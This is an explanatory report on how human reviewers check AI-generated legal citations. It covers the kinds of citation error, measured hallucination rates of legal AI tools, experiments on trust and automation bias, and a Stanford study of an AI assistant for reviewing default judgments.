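# Human review of AI legal answers: why reviewers approve wrong citations and which review methods catch them

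## What can be wrong with an AI legal citation, and what a reviewer has to check

Legal AI assistants answer legal questions in prose and cite the cases, statutes or case documents behind each answer. Lawyers use them to research and to draft briefs, and people who cannot get a lawyer use them to write their own court papers. The answers are sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is human review. Before an answer goes to a client or a court, a person does a citation check, comparing each citation with its source to see whether the source exists, contains the quoted words, supports the statement and is still valid law. In American courts, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for all of it, whichever tool produced the draft.

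Courts still receive filings that cite nonexistent cases, even though a person approved them. How often reviewers let errors through depends first on the kind of error. A reviewer can expose some wrong citations in seconds, but others require reading a judgment carefully or searching for judgments that the answer doesn't mention.

### How an assistant produces a citation

A large language model, the kind of program underneath these assistants, writes by predicting likely text from patterns in its training material. An American case citation has a fixed form (party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a year), so a model with no access to a law library can easily fill in the form with names and numbers that look right. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who collects court decisions on such errors, made this point in The Straits Times' *Courts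 cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A model's training material also stops at some date, so it can miss later changes in the law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which applied the *Chevron* doctrine in an administrative law exam although the Supreme Court had overruled it. The model's training material ended in May 2024, and the ruling came in June.

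Products for lawyers usually add a search step, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. As Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hallucination-Free?*, a search engine first picks a handful of documents from a legal database. The program then gives the language model both the question and those documents, and the model writes an answer. The links in the answer normally open real documents, but the model still composes the sentences, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a sentence agrees with the document it links to.

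The search can go wrong too, because relevance in law depends on jurisdiction, date and court as well as wording. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI, the assistant from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it produced *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

### Five ways a citation fails

A fabricated citation names a case, statute or document that does not exist. A famous example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers had used ChatGPT for research. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) records at least six invented decisions in their submission, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A reviewer can catch this error by pasting the citation into a service such as CourtListener, a free case database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, and seeing whether the case comes up.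 *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) warns that a hit shows only that the case exists. A miss is not quite conclusive either. CourtListener's matching tool covers more than 18 million citations, but no database holds every case, so a careful reviewer tries a second one before calling a case invented.

A misquotation is quoted text that does not appear in the cited source. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer over a brief with seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Filings can also misquote documents in the case file. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), written by two litigators, describes a breach-of-contract lawsuit in which none of the quoted provisions appeared in the contract.

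A reviewer can check a quotation by opening the source and searching for the words. Software can do the searching once someone has the right document. But a match doesn't show whether the court was speaking for itself or reporting what someone else said. For example, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters tool, said that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The opinion contains nearly that phrase, but the court was describing what the defendant company had announced.

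That last example is a misgrounded citation, one to a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. In a starker example, the same Westlaw tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had encountered this problem in everyday work with Westlaw and Lexis tools, where the text sounded reasonable but the cited case did not stand for the principle.

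A reviewer can find a misgrounded citation only by reading the cited passage and enough of the surrounding opinion to know who is speaking and what the court decided. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Whether a passage supports a claim is also partly a matter of judgment. When a fourth person independently re-graded 48 of the answers in their test using written criteria, the two gradings agreed on 85.4%. That is substantial agreement, but trained people with time and instructions still differed on about one answer in seven.

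An AI answer may also rely on law that has since been overturned. When asked about searches of a car whose driver cannot produce identification, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. A reviewer can check for this with a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a case. Commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions, and Free Law Project is still building a free one.

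A citator can miss an overruled rule because it rates the case cited, not the rule the case is cited for. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion regulations two years after the Supreme Court had overruled it, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, an Iowa case that merely described the test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and Magesh and colleagues noted in their earlier preprint that it carried a positive citator symbol. They also saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases with no citation at all, and suspected that the product was suppressing citations that its own citator had flagged. If so, reviewers have no citation to check where the risk of error is greatest.

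Finally, an answer can leave out opposing authority even when every citation is real, accurate and current. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, answered that the law could bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a firearm in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The article it cited describes the federal ban on possession and then adds that the Fifth Circuit had held that ban unconstitutional, which was the law there when the researchers asked in spring 2024. A reviewer could have caught this omission by reading further in the article. More often, the contrary case is in a document that the answer does not name, and the reviewer has to research the question afresh. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore lists omitted authority among the things to evaluate, along with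 whether a source governs in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case.

A reviewer can check at a glance only whether a cited case exists, because that depends on the citation alone. A clerk with no legal training can look up the case without reading the sentence the citation is meant to support. To check a quotation, the reviewer has to compare it with the full text. Checking a claim about a case requires reading the court's reasoning, and checking whether a rule still holds requires looking at everything decided since. If the answer omits an authority, the reviewer has no given text to compare with.

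### How often the tools err

The best-known test of commercial tools is now dated. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, preregistered 202 questions so that they could not choose questions by their results, and tested three products between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on a third. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% in the same test, according to figures reproduced by LLRX.

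Refusals and incomplete answers complicate the comparison. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate and properly supported answer to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI did so for 19% and gave an incomplete answer or none to 62%, so only about half of its complete answers met that standard.

These rates are percentages of answers, and an answer with nine sound citations and one bad one counts as hallucinated, so the 17% does not estimate the share of citations that are wrong. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions to test vendors' claims that retrieval had nearly solved the problem, and they say their figures do not estimate the rate in everyday use. The products have also changed since the test, and Lexis+ AI was changing even during it.

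It is easy to misreport what a study counted. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about measuring citation errors in law, reports that the Stanford team found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". The source is real and the numbers are right, but the team counted every false or unsupported statement, and invented cases were only part of that. Checking that the source exists would not catch this error.

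The most recent scores for newer tools come from an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, which covered products as they were that July. According to LLRX, the specialised legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and a comparison group of lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of many jurisdictions. LLRX lists Alexi, Midpage, Counsel Stack and ChatGPT as the products tested, but not Lexis or Westlaw, so we cannot tell from these scores whether the tools in the Stanford test have improved. The lawyers' lower score suggests that a reviewer who judges an answer from memory may well know less than the tool, so the reviewer's advantage has to come from opening the source.

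*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which newer models did not consistently hallucinate fewer citations. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by the strongest models of 2026. The briefs sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Hicks gives no rates but says the cases cited in such passages are real. If that pattern holds, more of the remaining errors will be ones that a lookup cannot find.

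### What a list of caught errors can and cannot tell

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the number of AI errors in court. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December. The count reached about 1,600 in June 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 entries as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

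A running total like this can only go up, even when fewer cases are added each quarter. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

A rise or fall in the number of entries on the list doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many citations AI tools have produced for court filings. The list also can't show how often reviewers miss wrong citations, because it leaves out those that a reviewer removed before filing and those that got past the reviewer, the opponent and the judge. Suppose that courts caught every bad filing and the list had 100 entries. Reviewers could have seen 200 bad drafts and let half of them through, or seen 10,000 and let through one in a hundred, and the list would be the same. Many entries probably had no separate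 reviewer, since by Vaquill AI's count 885 of the American ones involve people representing themselves.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. These figures cover only the errors that somebody caught. Invented cases are the easiest to catch, so they probably make up a larger share of documented errors than of all errors.

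### How to score a reviewer

Measuring how well a reviewer catches wrong citations requires a batch in which the wrong ones are already known. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong citations that the reviewer approves. Recall is the share that the reviewer rejects, or one minus the false-acceptance rate.

Three hypothetical reviewers each review the same 100 citations, of which 5 are wrong, including 2 to invented cases. The first approves everything. The second looks up each citation but doesn't read the source. The third reads the sources and catches 4 of the 5 errors but, out of caution, also rejects 6 correct citations.

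| Reviewer | Wrong citations approved | Sound citations rejected | Correct decisions | False-acceptance rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Lookup only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 97% | 60% | 40% |
| Reads the sources | 1 of 5 | 6 of 95 | 93% | 20% | 80% |

The reviewer who approves everything makes the correct decision 95% of the time but catches none of the wrong citations. The reviewer who reads the sources ranks last by number of correct decisions. The 6 needless rejections create extra work, because someone has to look at those citations again, but they do not put a false statement before a court.

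Even with 80% recall, a reviewer will often miss at least one error, and one can be enough for a sanction. If the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each of the 5 wrong citations, the chance of catching all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About two in three such filings would still go out with at least one wrong citation.

In ordinary practice, nobody knows which 5 are wrong. Over-approval, which means approving wrong outputs that a proper check would have rejected, therefore tends to go unnoticed until an opponent or a judge looks for the case. Researchers avoid this problem by using planted errors, which are mistakes they deliberately add to the material.

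## Experiments on why people accept answers that carry citations

Citations help a review when people open them and compare the source with the answer. If people instead take the citation itself as a sign that the answer is reliable, it may only make a wrong answer look better. Several recent experiments have measured what people do, but mostly with paid online participants who had no legal training and nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to lawyers.

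### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, started from the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to see no citations, one citation or five. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. The researchers had cut the answers to three sentences at most.

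A program, rather than the chatbot, supplied the citations. For some participants, it searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and attached the top one or five results. Others got random citations, which were pages the program had found for earlier participants' questions. Everyone saw only small bracketed numerals until they rested the mouse pointer on one, which showed a web address.

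The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance, so a single citation seems to have had nearly all the effect. The differences are modest on a ten-point scale and less certain than the paper reports, because its published analysis code treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten of them, and some people rate everything highly.

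Ding and colleagues' analysis does not establish that random citations increase trust, although they state this in their abstract. In the main regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once, citations add 0.39 points to trust, but random ones lose 0.27 of that. Trust is therefore about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and they report no test of that difference. Their only direct comparison between random citations and no citations is limited to cases where participants had checked the random citations. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

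Even the 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. A numeral linked to a random page looks like any other until the reader hovers over it, which participants seldom did. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers any less. The gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a numeral, which displayed the address of the page. Participants did not have to open or read the page, so the share of answers that anyone compared with a source was probably lower. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. These were 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations and 24 of the 96 who saw one. Some of the extra checks in the five-citation group may have been accidental, because there were more numerals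 on the screen.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or the web address may have made them suspicious. If suspicion prompts checks, it is a poor guide for legal reviewers, because a misgrounded citation is often attached to a sentence that sounds right.

Citations made people in the experiment somewhat more trusting, and few checked the cited sources. But nobody scored the chatbot's answers for correctness, so the extra trust may often have been deserved, and the experiment can't show whether citations led anyone to accept an error.

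### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger data set, shows that people prefer answers with more citations. The researchers also examined whether the citations supported the claims they were attached to. Their website showed visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, normally from AI models with web search, and asked which was better. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025.

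To see what went with winning, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning head-to-head results into strengths. With one added feature, such as the number of citations, it has the form

log (odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + β × (difference in the feature)

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature won more often. For the number of citations β was 0.21.

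For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to and label the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. One more unit of supporting citations on the paper's normalised scale was associated with a 34% increase in odds (β = 0.29, e^0.29 ≈ 1.34), and one more unit of irrelevant citations with a 31% increase (β = 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, and others accompanied a claim that differed slightly from the page's content. Both kinds would be misgrounded citations in a legal answer.

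Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, and a more thorough answer may be better for reasons unrelated to its citations. The labels came from a model, which can be wrong. Voting for the better of two answers also differs from approving one for use. Still, a reader who opened the sources should have had little reason to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. A developer who trained a model on votes like these would also reward irrelevant citations.

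Ding and colleagues found no advantage for five citations over one, which seems to conflict with this result. But their participants saw one answer at a time, and the difference between two citations and eight is easier to notice when the answers are shown side by side.

### What happens when the cited answer is wrong

The best evidence on wrong answers favours citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. Answers appeared with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to web pages. Every participant saw all the combinations.

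The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta was wrong. A wrong answer with links therefore resembled a misgrounded citation, because someone who read the pages could discover the error. In the results below, a participant counts as having accepted an answer if their own final answer matched it, so the first column of figures is the false-acceptance rate.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when correct | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
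|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 5.47 |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones only when there were links.

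Links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Some of that confidence came from people who had found the right answer, but most people in that condition had not. Links can therefore reassure most readers even though they help a minority find the error. The increase in confidence fits with the higher trust ratings that Ding and colleagues found.

An AI legal assistant normally gives both reasons and citations, so the last row is the closest to a lawyer's situation. In that condition, participants accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. Many would have been wrong anyway, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly without help. Not all of the acceptance was therefore over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI recommendation on a question that people would get right without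 the AI.

Adding an explanation also makes links less effective at protecting people from wrong answers. Whether the explanation is worth including depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same at other error rates, people would get more questions right with links alone when Theta was right less than about 57% of the time, and with both links and an explanation when it was right more often than that. But this calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, which isn't true for a court filing.

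Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When participants opened a link under a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Across all answers with links, participants took about twice as long when they opened one (2.11 minutes, compared with 1.08). Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

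Participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers even after opening a source. In legal review, a record of which links someone opened would therefore be weak evidence of which errors they found.

People also drew conclusions from links without opening them. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave none. Judging an answer by whether it has sources would not catch a fluent legal answer with a full set of citations that don't support its claims.

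Participants could have spotted some errors without checking a source. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. However, the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

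Being watched may have made people click on sources more often. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and their source-clicking rate was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The two set-ups differed in many ways, but Kim and colleagues note that thinking aloud can itself change behavior.

### Why a reviewer has reasons to approve

Reading a source takes time, and finding an error creates more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work with 2,784 participants, who extracted greenhouse gas emissions figures from ten tables in company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure that participants believed was from an AI, and they had to judge whether it was right. The table itself contained the correct figure.

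Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who did not have to. Marking an error meant extra work for them, which they could avoid by approving the suggestion.

Citation review has the same imbalance. A lawyer who rejects a citation, unlike one who approves it, has to look for another authority and perhaps rewrite the argument around it, and may find that no authority supports the point. The pressure to approve is probably worst just before a deadline, when there's no time to fix the problems a careful check would find. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

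The researchers also offered some participants a bonus for good performance, but it had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything else they measured. In a survey about AI and automation a week before the task, some participants had expressed scepticism, and they caught errors more reliably. Those most favourable to automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Researchers can't assign people an attitude, so some other trait that tends to go with scepticism may explain the careful work. But if the pattern holds in law firms, the colleague who likes the tool best may be a poor choice to check its output.

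The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The report says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. One possible remedy it lists is to give users accurate expectations of a system's performance, which warnings also aim to do.

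Most citations are sound, and this creates a difficulty beyond the effort of checking them. In visual search experiments, such as those with simulated baggage X-rays, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A common explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

The size of the effect in citation checking is unknown, because reading a judgment isn't much like scanning an image and neither Kim and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues set out to vary the overall share of wrong answers. Beck and colleagues do cite some research on automated advice that is consistent with the effect. In that research, automation bias grew after a system had performed well, and people made more errors when they saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses. A lawyer who has checked fifty sound citations from the same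 tool has likewise seen its strengths first.

This matters more as the tools improve. Suppose a new version of a tool cuts the share of wrong citations from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds an error, goes from missing 30% of them to missing 60%. In 1,000 citations, the reviewer used to let through 30 of the 100 wrong ones and now lets through 6 of 10. The filings contain fewer wrong citations even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Even a reviewer who missed every error would now let through only 10, which is still fewer than the earlier 30.

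But the reviewer now checks 1,000 citations to catch 4 errors instead of 70. The hours become harder to justify, and the tool's record makes it easier to approve citations without checking them carefully. A reviewer who does well on a test batch full of planted errors may also do noticeably worse on real work, where errors are scarce.

### Do the findings carry over to lawyers?

There are good reasons to expect lawyers to do better than online participants. Lawyers can read a judgment, they are responsible for what they sign, and a court can punish them for errors. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared experiments on AI systems that support data analysis to try to explain why only some found automation bias. Many of the experiments that found it used paid online workers, who judged matters in which they had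 no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when professionals did tasks that matched their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the recommendations properly.

Expertise alone did not protect people from automation bias. The survey includes studies in which participants with relevant training, such as medical students, showed the bias while doing an artificial task like labelling articles by topic. It is therefore hard to say whether a legal reviewer resembles these participants. A lawyer deciding how to argue a client's case is doing her own work and has good reason to care whether a precedent holds. A junior colleague checking forty citations in someone else's brief the night before it is due may be closer to the medical students.

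Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that searching through text or images is tiring, and that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. A legal reviewer who did this would miss any authority that the answer had omitted.

Judges who use risk scores are the best-studied group of legal professionals working with automated advice. In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, and the judge sees the estimate before deciding on bail or a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and found no sign that judges rely too much on these scores, which they frequently override. The only randomised trial in real courts covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more and no less accurate than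 those of judges without the tool. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence shrank over the years, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

The judges would have reached many of the same decisions unaided, so the 70% figure doesn't measure reliance. The Virginia trend and the frequent overrides are better evidence that these judges used their own judgment.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left legal research tools and document generation out of their review, and a risk score differs from a cited answer in ways that matter here. The score is a single prediction calculated from a few recorded facts, such as the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment. The judge has the case file, sees the defendant and can weigh things the program has no data on, such as signs of remorse. In one study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they made good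 use of information it lacked. But a lawyer who asks an AI assistant about an unfamiliar point of law usually has no independent view to compare with the answer.

Overriding a score is also easy, because the judge has to make the decision anyway. She may do it because she is more lenient than the formula, without having spotted a mistake. Rejecting an AI-drafted paragraph takes more effort, because the paragraph is part of the finished work and someone has to replace it. In the emissions task, this kind of extra work made participants accept more errors.

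A judge can't verify a risk score when she makes her decision, because nobody yet knows what the defendant will do, so she has to use her own judgment. A cited answer contains many statements that a reader could check immediately, but each citation makes checking seem unnecessary by suggesting that the statement would hold up. Judges' restraint towards risk scores is therefore weak evidence of how legal reviewers handle cited text. A Stanford experiment on default judgments tested that question more directly.

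## The Stanford experiment on reviewing default judgments with cited AI recommendations

A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered the lawsuit. In Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over a debt respond, so in most of these cases court staff, rather than an opponent, have to find the flaws in the plaintiff's papers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe an AI tool they built for this work and a controlled experiment on whether it helps. The reviewers had legal training and checked real court files, so the experiment is closer to legal review than the studies of online participants.

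### What the court has to check

The plaintiffs in the study are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from the original lender and sue for the money. An account can be sold several times before anyone sues. California therefore requires a debt buyer to state certain facts in the complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit, and to support them with business records and a sworn declaration before the court enters a default judgment. The requirements appear to have some effect. *More Paper in California*, Debt Collection Lab's study of more than 1.6 million cases filed between 2011 and 2020, found that default judgments became less common for debt buyers relative to original lenders.

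The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the country, sends its staff as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year. Stanford's Rhode Center, which works with the court on the project, calls it a national leader for having staff check the requests at all. From the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours available, Worledge and colleagues estimate that staff spend about four minutes on each case. In that time they must verify over a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages, which leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement, or about four seconds per page.

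For the study, the researchers and the court grouped the rules into seven requirements. The amount requested must not exceed the amount demanded in the complaint. The file must show that the person agreed to the debt, and it must contain a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, from someone who knows the records. It must also contain evidence of the debtor's last known address and of the balance at "charge-off", when the original lender wrote the debt off as a loss. Documents must show that the last payment was made no more than four years before the lawsuit. The debt buyer must also document the chain of title, meaning every company that has bought the debt since charge-off.

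### Defective requests that the court approved

Before testing the tool, the researchers audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three law student assistants independently checked each case against written guidelines, and the majority decided. They found a defect that should have prevented a default judgment in 4% of the cases, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the amounts were inconsistent and the court should have awarded less. Technical errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first appeared in 32%. If 4% is typical, the court grants more than a thousand unjustified default judgments a year.

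About half of the audited cases were chosen because the court had granted them, so they can't show how often it rejects bad requests. The others came from a random sample of requests. Worledge and colleagues mostly give the size of this group as 92, but write 96 in one place. Six of the 92 had disqualifying defects, and the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the audit covered. Its false-acceptance rate for such defects was therefore 100%, but this is based on only six cases.

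Court staff had done these reviews by hand, so automation bias can't explain the approvals. The four-minute limit is a more likely cause, since the student assistants needed 14 minutes on average to apply the guidelines to a case. Some of the smaller errors may also be debatable, because the assistants' independent judgments agreed in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. The assistants also used the court's list of requirements as it stood in September 2025, after the lawsuits had begun.

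### How the Default Assistant selects its quotations

The tool, called the Default Assistant, gives a recommendation on each requirement and leaves the decision to the reviewer. It divides most requirements into narrower questions, such as whether the complaint states the date of the last payment, and handles each in the same way:

1. Text-recognition software converts the PDF files, some of them scans, into text and preserves the layout of tables.
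2. A search selects the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that it needs to answer the question.
4. A matching program looks for each quotation in the original file, allowing for small differences in spacing and wording. If it finds the passage, it replaces the model's copy with the text from the file. If it doesn't, it discards the quotation.
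5. The model receives only the quotations and tables that remain. It then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer sees the recommendation and the quotations together and can open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. In one example, the assistant marks the last-payment question as satisfied, gives the date as 4 December 2022, and quotes the sentence in the complaint that states this date.

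Many other systems write the answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and then look for sources. Earlier research that Worledge and colleagues cite found that systems made fewer unsupported claims when they selected evidence before writing.

The matching step should remove nearly all fabricated citations and misquotations, but misgrounded citations remain possible because the model can draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation. The tool can also miss evidence, because the search returns at most ten pages and a conflicting balance may be on a page it did not select. The researchers say the search rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

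### Why quotations might help a reviewer

The design follows an argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Most experiments found that people were no better at noticing bad AI advice when the AI explained itself, contrary to researchers' hopes. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the advice is correct. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the program reached its answer.

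Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in a few seconds by tracing it. Tracing can confirm that there is a way through, but it can't show that there isn't one, because another path may work even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three, the pair did better both with and without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

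A quotation from a court file can work like the drawn path. To confirm that the complaint states a payment date, a reviewer only has to read the quoted sentence. "Not Satisfied" is harder to confirm because no quotation can prove that a document is missing, so the reviewer has to search the file. Chain of title is also harder because the reviewer has to check each sale and how the sales connect.

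### How the experiment worked

The 66 participants, all law students, had 80 minutes of training that the researchers had designed with a court attorney who specialises in default judgments. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the same checklist and links to the same files. Each student was to review 12 cases, with ten minutes for each. When the time ran out, the website recorded any unfinished checklist items as satisfied.

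The researchers did not plant any errors. About 6% of the items that students reviewed were defective. That rate is closer to ordinary practice than the 50% that Kim and colleagues used, but it left few defects to catch.

If 66 students each reviewed 12 cases, there should be 792 reviews, or 396 per group if the groups were equal. Worledge and colleagues analyse 204 per group and do not explain the difference. They also describe no statistical adjustment for the same student reviewing several cases, so their results may be less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

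### What the students caught and what they missed

Students with the assistant were more accurate, averaging about 94% per requirement compared with 88% for students without it. This is a gain of 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% in relative terms, which is the figure often quoted. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. At that pace, all seven requirements take a little over four minutes, close to the time court staff have, instead of nearly six.

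In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, links made people slower. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, participants spent 0.89 minutes per question without links and 1.39 minutes with them, probably because participants without links had nothing to look up. The law students had to find the evidence in the file either way, and the assistant did much of the searching. Except for the sworn declaration, the time savings in the table below were largest where the evidence was spread over many pages, which is also where accuracy rose most.

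The published precision (the share of rejections that were justified) and recall are enough to estimate how many errors of each kind each group made in its 204 reviews. In each column, the first figure is for students without the assistant and the second for students with it.

| Requirement | Accuracy | Defects caught | Sound items rejected | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 78% → 88% | 29 → 31 of 32 | 42 → 23 | 34% |
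| Debtor's address | 85% → 92% | 13 → 12 of 19 | 25 → 9 | 31% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% → 91% | 11 → 17 of 18 | 13 → 18 | 24% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% → 95% | 11 → 12 of 14 | 26 → 9 | 30% |
| Chain of title | 88% → 93% | 3 → 3 of 6 | 22 → 11 | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% → 98% | none present | 10 → 4 | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | none present | 7 → 3 | 30% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the last payment date, the debtor's address and the charge-off balance. The time savings were significant for everything except chain of title and agreement to the debt.

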